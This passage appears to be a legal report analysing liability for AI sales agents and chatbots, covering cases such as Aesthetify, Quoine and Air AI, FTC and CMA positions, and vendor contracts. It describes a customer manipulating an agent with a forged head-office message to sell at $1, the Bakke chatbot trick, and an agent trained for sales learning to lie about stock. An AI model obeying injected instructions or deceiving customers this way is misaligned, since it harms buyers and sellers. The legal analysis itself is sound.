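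A German appeals court took a stricter approach in May 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, is run by two doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. A visitor asked the company's chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. In two later answers, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Neither doctor has a specialist qualification, and the company's website had never claimed that they did.

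The judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW won and published, treats these answers as the company's own commercial conduct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected three defences that a washing-machine retailer might also try:

- The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court replied that the company had put it into operation and could set limits on its answers. After the complaint, an added instruction and a keyword filter had stopped the false answers, which showed how much control the company had.
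- The company argued that an outside developer had built the chatbot using accurate material. The court held the company responsible for the developer as well.
- The company argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, so nobody would rely on the answers. The court found no evidence of this, and thought that many consumers trust a computer more than a person. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

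Because the answers were the company's own conduct, the court did not need to find that the company had been careless. It would have found carelessness anyway, since patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It ordered the company to stop making the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future breach. The judges left open whether a company is also responsible for a false statement that a user provokes with a leading question. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

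DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads the Canadian and German cases as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. A man named Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the court held that the chatbot was not the company's agent or messenger, that the company had not used it to communicate any intention to pay, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise.

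The Hangzhou ruling would do little to help the washing-machine retailer. Liang's chatbot answered questions on every subject, and its promise did not concern anything its developer sold. A retailer installs a sales agent to tell customers about its products and prices. The retailer's case would be closer to Liang's if its agent had offered $100,000 to a customer who caught it in an error, rather than a $720 machine.

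### What the British and American regulators say

The CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026 makes a business responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA also warns that a business may break the law if it does not check that its supplier has taken appropriate steps to train the agent. Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may have to compensate customers. A small shop that only changed the logo on a vendor's agent therefore answers to the CMA for what the agent tells people. Whether the shop can recover its losses from the vendor depends mostly on their contract.

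FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson prefers to compare agents with tools. At the Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he also criticised companies for describing agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to avoid liability. His comments followed a summer of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked another AI company, so he was not thinking mainly of sales agents. The comments have no legal force, but they make it hard to imagine the current FTC accepting an argument like Air Canada's.

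The two comparisons lead to the same result in ordinary cases, but they have different weaknesses. An employer is not always liable when an employee does something unconnected with the job, and a retailer might argue that an agent that invents a warranty has done the same. The comparison with a tool rules out that argument, since a tool has no purposes of its own. However, Ferguson's example concerns a tool that does what someone told it to do, and nobody told the agent to invent a warranty. The Hamm court's reasoning covers that case better. The retailer chose to have software talk to its customers and could limit what the software told them, so the retailer answers for what it says, even if the retailer didn't expect the particular statement.

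### Whether there is a contract

Contract law traditionally requires an agreement between two parties, but nobody at the retailer knew about any of the three sales. In the United States, a contract can still form without that knowledge. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that a person can make a contract with an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a human reviewing what it does. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The drafters assumed that such programs would stay within their programming, but they foresaw programs that learn and expected courts to adapt to them.

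The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly provides that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Both statutes leave the terms of the deal, and the effect of sellers' mistakes, largely to ordinary contract law. Under both, an electronic confirmation can serve as the signed record that American sales law normally requires for goods costing $500 or more.

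English courts reached a similar position without a statute. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying. In 2007 the High Court held that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued without their knowledge.

American courts were holding companies to their computers' decisions decades before shops put chatbots on their websites. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held the insurer to its computer's decision to reinstate a policy. Bockhorst's insurance had lapsed because he had not paid. At 12:45 one morning in October 1969, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque and told State Farm's local agent what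 had happened. The company's computer, which had no information about the accident, issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m., 44 minutes before the crash.

State Farm argued that it had never chosen to cover the accident and that the notice was the unavoidable product of a computer. The court disagreed, and Judge Alfred Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." But several employees had known about the accident before the notice went out, and the driver had hidden nothing. The case is therefore good authority against a retailer that blames its software, but a customer who was deceptive would have trouble relying on it.

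The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed what an automated system did. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the system's actions count as those of the person who uses it to take them. For a sales agent, that would normally be the retailer, not the software vendor.

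A retailer can try to prevent a contract from forming in the chat by stating in its terms, as many online shops do, that an order becomes binding only when the shop confirms it. If the agent offers a price of $700, the checkout program rejects it, and the customer knew about this condition, there may be no contract. But the offer still counts as the retailer's statement. A retailer whose agent regularly quotes prices that the checkout rejects is misleading people about price, regardless of its terms.

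### When the seller can escape a mistake

Courts have refused to enforce sales at a mistaken price when the buyer knew, or must have known, about the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when it meant the same price per piece. The English court would not enforce the deal because the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade had been about prices per piece, so the buyer must have noticed. In Singapore's *Digilandmall* case, a website offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and a group of buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The buyers lost because they knew the price was an error.

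Legal systems differ in what the seller has to prove about the customer.

| Rule | What the customer must have known | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English and Singaporean common law | That the seller was mistaken about a term, such as the price | No contract |
| Singapore's additional rule of fairness | What a reasonable person would have realised, if the customer also acted unconscionably | A court can set the contract aside |
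| General American contract law | Enough to have reason to know of the mistake, or nothing if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable | The seller can cancel, unless it bore the risk of the mistake |
| UNCITRAL's Model Law | That the seller did not expect the system's action, or enough that they should have known | The customer cannot rely on the action, if the seller could not reasonably have expected it |

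EU consumer law leaves pricing errors to national contract law, and German law is more generous to sellers than the rules above. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let a shop cancel the sale of a laptop for €245. An employee had entered the right price, €2,650, but software changed it on the way to the website. The shop could cancel even if the customer didn't know about the error, though German law can make a seller that cancels pay for losses the customer suffered by relying on the deal. A retailer that entered a floor price of $720 but whose agent sold at $700 might also argue that software changed what it intended. It is less clear that this argument works when the software was supposed to choose the price.

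The mistake usually has to concern a term of the contract, not just the reasons for making it. This distinction mattered in the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the market's orders. As those orders disappeared, the exchange's software flagged two traders as borrowers who might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

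The only offers left came from a trading firm called B2C2. When its program had too little market data, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. In 13 trades, B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that the trades were binding contracts even though no person on either side had known about them. The two traders had wrongly believed that the exchange would work properly, but the majority found that they were not mistaken about the price, because each program had done what its programmer designed it to do. By the same reasoning, a retailer cannot cancel a sale just because its agent used last month's costs and misjudged the profit.

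### The sale at $700

The retailer will almost certainly have to honour the first sale. The customer haggled the price down to 26% below list and could not have known that the agent's private limit was $720. The retailer paid $700 for the machine, so it breaks even, and the result is clearly not unconscionable.

If a human salesperson had made this sale, the law of agency would reach the same result through apparent authority. A business that puts someone in a sales position is bound by the kind of deal that salespeople normally make, even if it has privately told that person not to make it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments, not legal agents, so the rule applies to software only by analogy. But the reason for the rule is just as good here, because the retailer could have put the limit in its checkout program, while the customer could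 do nothing about it.

The retailer could point out that the majority in *Quoine* described the parties as content to accept what their algorithms did, at least within "their programmed parameters", and that $700 was outside the agent's parameters. That argument seems weak against a customer who couldn't see them. It is stronger if the agent had revealed its $720 limit earlier in the chat and the customer then talked it into ignoring the limit, although shops do sometimes go lower than they said they would.

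### The sale at $1

Suppose the second customer pasted in a message that looked like an instruction from the retailer's head office, setting all prices to $1 for a test. The agent confirmed the order, and the checkout program had no minimum price. The agent's statement counts as the retailer's, and the electronic transactions statutes do not invalidate the sale. But the customer knew that the retailer did not mean to sell a $950 machine for $1. The retailer can therefore get out of the sale under every rule in the table, and it can also argue fraud because the message was forged.

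In December 2023, Chris Bakke got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. He had first instructed it to agree with everything and to call each offer legally binding. The dealer did not hand over the car, and Bakke does not appear to have sued.

A price of $400 would be a much harder case to decide. If the customer used a forged message, the answer is the same as for $1. But a customer who simply kept bargaining might honestly think that the machine was an old model or had been on display. In England the retailer would then probably lose. In the US it could argue that a $300 loss on one machine makes the deal unconscionable. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), the California Supreme Court excused a dealer from selling a used Jaguar for $25,995 after a newspaper misprinted its price of $37,995. However, a court may decide that a party bears the risk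 of its own mistake. Unlike the Jaguar dealer, a retailer that lets a language model set prices without a hard limit has chosen to take a well-known risk.

### The sale with an invented warranty

The third customer paid $720, a price the retailer had approved, and the agent wrote, "I'll include five years of free repairs." This promise probably binds the retailer. Shops often include extras to close a sale, so the customer had no reason to suspect a mistake. Under American sales law, a seller's promise about the goods can become an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller did not intend to give one. A trader's free guarantee is also legally binding in the EU and the UK. MME (2026), a law firm, warns that incorrect chatbot statements about products, prices or delivery can lead to contractual obligations and warranty claims.

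What the customer must prove depends on whether they sue on a contract or, like Moffatt, for negligence. Suppose the machine breaks in the fourth year and the repair costs $240. If the warranty is part of the contract, the retailer owes the $240. In a negligence claim, the customer would also have to show that the false promise caused a loss, for example because they would otherwise have bought a machine with a real five-year warranty. A customer who would have bought this machine anyway therefore has a poor negligence claim.

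The retailer's terms may state that only its written documents count and that the chat agent cannot change them. An American court might enforce such a clause, particularly if the customer saw it before paying. Relying on one is much riskier in Europe. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists clauses that limit a seller's duty to honour "commitments undertaken by his agents" as potentially unfair, and the UK has kept a similar entry. The drafters had human agents in mind, but a court that accepts the CMA's comparison with employees would have little reason to treat software differently.

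The retailer also can't normally cancel the warranty and keep the sale. If it proved a mistake, the usual remedy would undo the whole contract, so the retailer would have to take back a used machine and refund the $720. A wilder promise, such as a new machine every year for life, would be more like the $1 sale, because few customers could honestly believe it.

### Whose knowledge counts

In these three sales the retailer made the mistake, and the customer is a person whose knowledge a court can judge from the chat. The law is harder to apply when the customer makes the mistake and the retailer's agent takes advantage of it. Suppose a customer writes that they want a washing machine and the matching dryer, and the agent offers "$850 for the set", which covers only the washing machine and its installation kit. The customer accepts, thinking the set includes both appliances. Their misunderstanding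 is obvious from the chat, but no employee has read it. To set the contract aside for mistake, the customer may have to show that the retailer knew about it.

The majority in *Quoine* looked for that knowledge in the programmer, and said a court should ask whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and designed the program to profit from this. The trial judge had considered only what the programmer knew when writing the software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the appeal court extended the period until the contract was made. Someone who learns of the problem later and leaves the program running to exploit it therefore has the relevant knowledge too. B2C2's programmer had added the fallback price mainly as a precaution and had not foreseen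 these trades.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's approach as unrealistic, because a programmer can't know about a mistake that someone else will make later. But they also recognised that if only knowledge at the moment of sale counted, a company could avoid the doctrine by letting software make its contracts. The appeal judges answered that the programmer needs to foresee only the kind of mistake, not its details. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have realised on learning the circumstances of the trades. The majority thought it artificial to imagine a human checking a sale that the parties had agreed to leave to machines.

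The majority's test depends on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, so a court can work backwards from the result to what the programmer intended. A sales agent built on a language model is not deterministic in this way, and nobody wrote a rule about the word "set". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* therefore treats such systems as a separate problem. A court looking for the programmer's intention could consider the employee who wrote the agent's instructions, the vendor's engineers or the developer that trained the model, but probably none of them ever thought about dryers.

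The customer has a better argument under *State Farm*. The court treated the insurer as knowing everything its departments knew, as well as what a prudent person would have found out from information the company already had. By that reasoning, a retailer that stores a transcript in which the customer asks for a dryer arguably knows about the mistake. But people at State Farm actually knew about the accident, and treating a stored chat as knowledge goes much further. Mance's approach would also favour the customer, because anyone who read the conversation would see the problem at once.

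Judges may find a compromise by looking at how the retailer tests its agent. If the retailer noticed that one version's use of "set" confused customers, and kept that version because it sold more, the people running the agent knew enough to meet even the majority's test in *Quoine*. If nobody noticed, the customer would do better to rely on the law of deception, which depends on whether the offer was likely to mislead, not on what the retailer knew.

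## How liability divides between the AI vendor and the seller

A customer who is owed compensation for an AI agent's false statement can normally claim it from the retailer, whether the fault lies in the retailer's own data or instructions, the vendor's software, or the underlying model. The source of the fault matters to the retailer, which wants to recover the money, and to a regulator deciding which company to pursue.

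### Four faults behind the chat window

Suppose the retailer pays a vendor $40,000 a year for its sales agent, and four things go wrong:

- The retailer's product data give a machine's height as 82 centimetres when it is 85, and the agent repeats the figure to customers with low counters.
- The retailer instructs the agent to tell hesitant customers that an offer ends in ten minutes, although the same offer will be there tomorrow.
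- The agent tells customers that a machine has a steam programme. The product data were correct, and the retailer had told the agent to mention only features in the data.
- The vendor trained the agent on the conversations that produced the most sales, and the agent learned to tell customers that only two machines were left. Nobody at the retailer knew.

| Fault | Who answers to the customer | Who answers to the regulator | Who can recover from whom |
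|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong product data | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer from the manufacturer, if the wrong figure came from there |
| Invented urgency | The retailer | The retailer, and the vendor if it supplied the line or knew about it | The vendor from the retailer, if the vendor has to pay anyone |
| Invented feature | The retailer | The retailer, and the vendor if it made false claims about the agent | The retailer from the vendor, if the contract covers it, and usually only up to a cap |
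| Misleading sales training | The retailer, and possibly the vendor | The retailer, and the vendor if it knew or hid what the training did | The retailer from the vendor, with a better chance than for the other faults |

The retailer is liable to the customer whatever caused the agent's false statement, because the agent's statements count as the retailer's. The cause mainly affects how the loss is then divided among the retailer, the vendor and the model developer. If the retailer instructed the agent in writing to invent a deadline, the instruction is strong evidence of intent, and a court is unlikely to help the retailer recover the cost of its deliberate deception. The loss is harder to divide when the agent invents a product feature without being told to, such as a steam programme, because the retailer could have tested the agent, the vendor could have checked the agent's replies against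 the product data, and the model developer could have trained a more reliable model.

The retailer's strongest claim against the vendor concerns the sales training, because the retailer could not see how the vendor trained the agent. The vendor could also have foreseen the risk, since El and Zou had already found that training for sales can increase misrepresentation.

The companies first have to establish which fault occurred. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task and within what limits. With such logs, the companies would quickly find the wrong height and the invented deadline. The logs are much less useful for telling an ordinary invention from a habit the agent learned in sales training, because both appear in the transcript as a departure from instructions. Comparing the agent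 before and after the training would provide the best evidence, but normally only the vendor has the earlier version.

### False claims about the agent: the Air AI case

A vendor is most clearly liable for what it tells the businesses that buy its product. Air AI, for example, advertised its AI agent as a replacement for human telephone sales representatives. It claimed the agent could hold conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, sound like a real person and do a full-time employee's whole job without training or management.

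According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the agent often could not place calls, schedule appointments or answer questions accurately. One buyer spent months preparing a test agent for a building company. It was supposed to answer questions about a few house plans, but it read aloud parts of its script that callers were not meant to hear, hung up on people, and made up answers when the buyer had not supplied any. He never presented it to the building company.

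Air AI charged up to $100,000 for a licence to use and resell its agent, often with a promise of a full refund. The FTC alleged that the company took roughly $19 million from buyers of its licences, software and business coaching. The company and its owners settled, and a federal court entered the order on 31 March 2026, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026). The order bans them from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it because they could not pay the full amount.

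The case shows that the FTC will protect a business that buys an AI sales agent, but it settles very little about protection for the people the agent talks to. The two charges under Section 5 concerned promised earnings and refunds, and only a charge under the telemarketing rules concerned the agent's performance. The agent's made-up answers were evidence that the product didn't work, and the FTC did not allege that they had deceived any house buyer. No judge ruled on any of the charges.

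The washing-machine retailer could still use the same theory. If the vendor had advertised an agent that "never invents product features", the agent's invented steam programme would be good evidence that the claim was false. The FTC has brought several such cases where the customers were businesses, and DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) notes that some concerned claims that lacked enough evidence, not just false ones.

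Under the FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy, a vendor might also be liable for what it fails to disclose. Retailers expect a sales agent to be trained to sell, so a vendor that did not mention this would mislead few of them. But they would not expect the training to make the agent lie about stock, and a vendor that knew of this effect and did not disclose it would have a much weaker defense.

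### Supplying the means of deception

A vendor can tell the retailer the truth and still help it deceive customers. American law has dealt with this since *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer sold clothing with labels that falsely described it as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the truth. The Supreme Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability.

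The FTC tried to apply the theory to generative AI in its case against Rytr, which sells a writing tool with more than 40 functions. In April 2021 Rytr added a function for writing customer reviews. Users entered keywords, chose a tone and received up to three drafts. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the drafts contained specific details the user had not supplied, and that a user who published one unchanged would therefore almost certainly be publishing a false review. According to the notice on GovInfo, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts.

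The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception, and separately with acting unfairly by offering the service. The complaint did not identify any draft that anyone had published. Rytr settled without admitting liability, according to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*. The final order of 16 December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials.

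Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the FTC was condemning a tool because someone might misuse it. He argued that on that theory, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be breaking the law. A customer could use Rytr to draft an honest review and then correct any mistakes.

Ferguson accepted that a supplier can be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. He cited *Waltham Watch* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name to a company and did nothing even though it knew the licensee was using the name to mislead people about who had made the licensee's clocks. Ferguson also pointed to copyright law, where the Supreme Court protected the makers of video recorders, which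 had many lawful uses, from liability, but not a company that distributed file-sharing software to promote copying.

Melissa Holyoak, the other dissenter, disputed the unfairness charge. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had no evidence that any draft had reached a consumer. She also thought honest businesses could benefit if the tool helped their customers write reviews.

On 22 December 2025, with Ferguson now in the chair, the FTC set the order aside by a vote of 2–0. Skadden found that the agency appeared to have reopened and set aside an order on its own initiative only once or twice before in two decades. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners recognised at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable:

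- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- It supplies a product or service that is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use its product to violate Section 5.

The commissioners concluded that Rytr fitted none of these. They also rejected the unfairness charge, because the complaint neither showed a likely injury nor properly weighed the tool's benefits.

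The decision therefore covers only one complaint and does not give AI vendors general immunity. The FTC made it, not a court, so a later FTC could take a different view, and state authorities can reach their own conclusions under their own laws. Rytr's users remain fully responsible for any fake reviews they published.

Ferguson's comparison with pencils is much weaker for sales agents. A pencil maker never sees what its customers write, but an agent's vendor often stores the conversations, so it may have reason to know about a deception soon after it starts. The vendor can also change the software quickly. Even in Rytr's case, 10,000 drafts from one subscriber look suspicious, although the number alone doesn't show that the subscriber published anything false.

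The vendor's liability for the invented deadline depends on who wrote the instruction behind it. If the vendor offers a ready-made instruction such as "tell the customer this price is about to expire", it has supplied deceptive marketing material. If the retailer wrote the instruction, the FTC would have to show that the vendor knew or had reason to know of the deception, for example because customers had complained to the vendor.

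Knowledge also matters for the misleading sales training, because an agent that can sell honestly isn't inherently deceptive. Suppose the vendor's own tests showed that false claims about stock rose from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 20 in 1,000 after training. The FTC could use those results against the vendor. A vendor that ran no tests would have less incriminating evidence on file, so a rule based on knowledge can reward companies for not testing. The phrase "reason to know" reduces this problem, since vendors can already learn about the risk from published research, but it's unclear how broadly the current FTC would apply it.

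### Ghost-written answers to customers

The FTC used the means and instrumentalities theory again in May 2026, in a case about a marketing service called "Active Listening". Cox Media Group, a media and marketing company, told small businesses that the service used AI to find potential customers from conversations near their smart devices. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies behind it were reselling email lists at a large markup.

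MindSift was one of two companies that supplied the service for Cox to sell under its own name. The FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift alleges that the company wrote sales copy for Cox and ghost-wrote Cox's answers to sceptical customers. DLA Piper considers this a traditional use of the theory, and apparently the first since the FTC set aside the Rytr order.

The FTC (2026) announced that the orders became final on 27 August 2026. Cox has to pay $880,000 and the two suppliers $25,000 each, so Cox, which dealt with the customers, is paying about 95% of the total. The settlement does not explain the split, and it would be rash to assume that other cases will be divided the same way.

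A sales agent also writes answers to customers in another company's name. Rytr's users decided whether to publish each draft, which made it easier to hold them alone responsible. Nobody at the washing-machine retailer decides whether to send the agent's reply, so the vendor looks more like MindSift than Rytr. However, MindSift prepared particular answers that its staff could read beforehand, whereas a vendor's staff never see most of what its agent writes. No court appears to have decided whether a vendor "furnishes" such replies.

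### Knowing assistance and acting for the seller

Section 5 does not generally prohibit helping someone else break it, but some narrower laws do prohibit helping violators. The FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule prohibits giving a telemarketer substantial help while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that it is breaking certain parts of the rule. This could cover a vendor whose agent phones customers and gives them false prices, but usually not one whose agent only answers chats on a website. In consumer finance, the Dodd-Frank Act similarly prohibits knowingly or recklessly giving substantial help to a company that treats consumers unfairly.

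A vendor may also be liable because it acts on the seller's behalf. Article 2 of the UCPD defines "trader" to include anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf. A vendor that only licenses software would probably argue that the retailer does the selling. That argument is much weaker if the vendor runs the agent itself, rewrites its instructions every week and takes 5% of each sale. An authority might then be able to pursue both companies for the same false claim about stock.

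An American court accepted a similar argument in employment law. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue a supplier of hiring software as an "agent" of the employers that used it. The applicant alleged that the employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to the software, and the judge did not decide whether this was true. But the discrimination statutes expressly cover an employer's agents, and Section 5 has no equivalent wording.

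Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not specify how the retailer, the vendor and the model developer should share the loss, so each can still argue that the others were at fault.

### What vendor contracts promise

For most retailers, getting money back depends on the contract with the vendor, but even generous refund terms can be worth little if the vendor has no money. Air AI's licence agreement promised dissatisfied buyers their money back "for any other reason at all", though not until 120 days after signing. At least four private plaintiffs sued the company in 2024, and it failed to defend at least three of the cases. In August that year, one of its owners told several customers that it was completely out of cash.

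Large software companies promise less. Salesforce, which sells a tool for building AI agents called Agentforce, uses a standard services agreement that illustrates the usual pattern:

- **Warranty:** the service will work materially as its documentation describes.
- **Cap:** neither side's total liability can exceed the fees for the previous twelve months, and neither side can claim lost profits or other indirect losses.
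- **Indemnity from the vendor:** Salesforce will defend the customer if someone alleges that the service infringes their intellectual property.
- **Indemnity from the customer:** the customer will defend Salesforce against claims that arise from the customer's unlawful use of the service.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. The vendor's indemnity would help the retailer if a software company sued over copied code, but not if shoppers sued over a steam programme. The retailer's indemnity could make it pay the vendor's costs if the retailer had told the agent to invent deadlines.

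The vendor usually has a similar contract with the model developer. Anthropic's commercial terms, as published in 2025, also limit liability to a year's fees. They make business customers responsible for deciding whether the model's output suits their purpose, and require them to warn their own users not to rely on its factual claims without checking them. A retailer that passed on this warning would be asking shoppers to check every factual claim its sales assistant made, but a general disclaimer of this kind rarely cures a specific false claim.

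Suppose the agent has told 2,000 buyers about the steam programme. The retailer refunds each of them $60 and spends another $30,000 on contacting customers and correcting orders, so the mistake costs $150,000. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, the retailer can recover at most $40,000, or 27% of its loss. It may recover nothing if the documentation warns that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, because an agent that invents a feature is then arguably working as described.

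The retailer has a stronger case over the false claims about stock if the vendor stated in its documentation that the agent follows the shop's data. It could also argue that the vendor misrepresented the product before the sale. Many legal systems do not let a company rely on a liability cap for its own fraud, so the retailer could recover far more than $40,000 if it proves the vendor knew its claim was false.

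American courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses. In the UK, a cap in a supplier's standard terms generally has to be reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, and German courts also review standard terms between businesses. A fine may be harder to pass on than a refund. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket company recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed, because the liability was the company's own. A retailer fined by the CMA could face the same objection if it sued its vendor to recover the fine.

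The CMA suggests that businesses use its guidance in discussions with a supplier when they buy an agent. A large retailer could also ask for test results, access to logs, notice of changes to the model and a higher liability cap for consumer claims. A small shop that pays $300 a month and accepts the terms with one click has no realistic chance of getting these.

### What European product liability law leaves out

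The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. An injured person may therefore be able to claim from a vendor or model developer without having a contract with it.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A customer who paid $950 for a machine without the promised steam programme has lost only money. Lawyers call this "pure economic loss", and according to the directive's preamble it does not by itself trigger liability. The retailer can't use the directive to recover its $150,000 either, because only natural persons can claim.

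The usual reason for the exclusion is that product liability is meant to protect people from dangerous products, leaving disappointing ones to contract law. A contract shows what the buyer paid and what the seller promised, and a manufacturer several steps away may not know either. The exclusion also protects manufacturers from financial claims by an almost unlimited number of people. This reasoning fits a sales agent less well than a washing machine, because a sales agent can hardly harm customers except through what it tells them.

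The directive might apply if the agent's advice caused physical harm. Suppose the agent tells a customer that a washing machine can stand on a dryer without a fixing kit, and the machine falls and breaks the customer's wrist. The customer would still have to show that the software was defective. Wrong information alone would not be enough, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It is uncertain whether a court would treat software that composes advice for one person differently from a printed column.

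In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over a company's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The directive would have helped the washing-machine customer only a little, since a retail sales agent is not normally high-risk and the presumption was narrower for other systems.

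The withdrawal leaves fault-based claims against vendors to national law. French law generally allows people to recover financial losses caused by someone else's fault. German law's basic rule protects the body, property and similar rights, so a claim for purely financial loss needs a more specific basis, such as intentional harm. Two customers who read the same false statement could therefore have different rights against the vendor, depending on which country's law applies.

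Consumers' rights against the retailer are more uniform. Since 2022, Article 11a of the UCPD has required member states to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. The gap in product liability is therefore a bigger problem for customers whose retailer has gone bankrupt and for retailers trying to recover what they have paid out.

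### The case for liability on whoever can best prevent the fault

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident.

Suppose the vendor supplies AI agents to 300 retailers, and each retailer pays $10,000 a year in refunds because its agent invents product features, for a total of $3 million. The vendor could check every claimed feature against the product data for $600,000 a year. A retailer could build its own version of the check for $20,000 a year. If only retailers are liable, none of them will spend $20,000 to avoid losing $10,000. The vendor loses nothing directly, so it may not spend the $600,000 either, even though its check would save the retailers $3 million.

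In theory, the retailers could solve this by contract: if each paid the vendor another $2,000 a year for the check, everyone would be better off. But a retailer may not know how often the agent invents features or whether the vendor's check works, and it has no easy way to coordinate with the other 299. Competition between vendors might help if they published comparable error rates. Otherwise, making the vendor liable for at least some of the losses gives it a more direct reason to prevent them.

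The same reasoning suggests that the retailer should be liable for the wrong height, because it can measure the machine, and for the invented deadline, which it could have prevented at no expense by not giving the instruction. The vendor should be liable under this reasoning for the misleading sales training, because it chose the training method and could test the result once for all its customers.

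Deciding who could have prevented a fault is harder when one company's precautions depend on the other's. The vendor's check works only if the retailer's data are correct. Making the vendor pay for every false statement would give retailers less reason to maintain their data or report problems, while making the retailer pay every time would give the vendor less reason to improve the agent. A court could divide the loss according to fault, but the companies would then have to argue about logs and training methods to settle refunds of $60.

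Customers should not have to prove whether the vendor or the retailer was at fault, because they have none of the evidence. Someone who was wrongly promised a steam programme should be able to claim from the retailer without first finding out whether the error came from a prompt, a database or a training run. The retailer can then pursue the vendor, if their contract leaves it a worthwhile claim.

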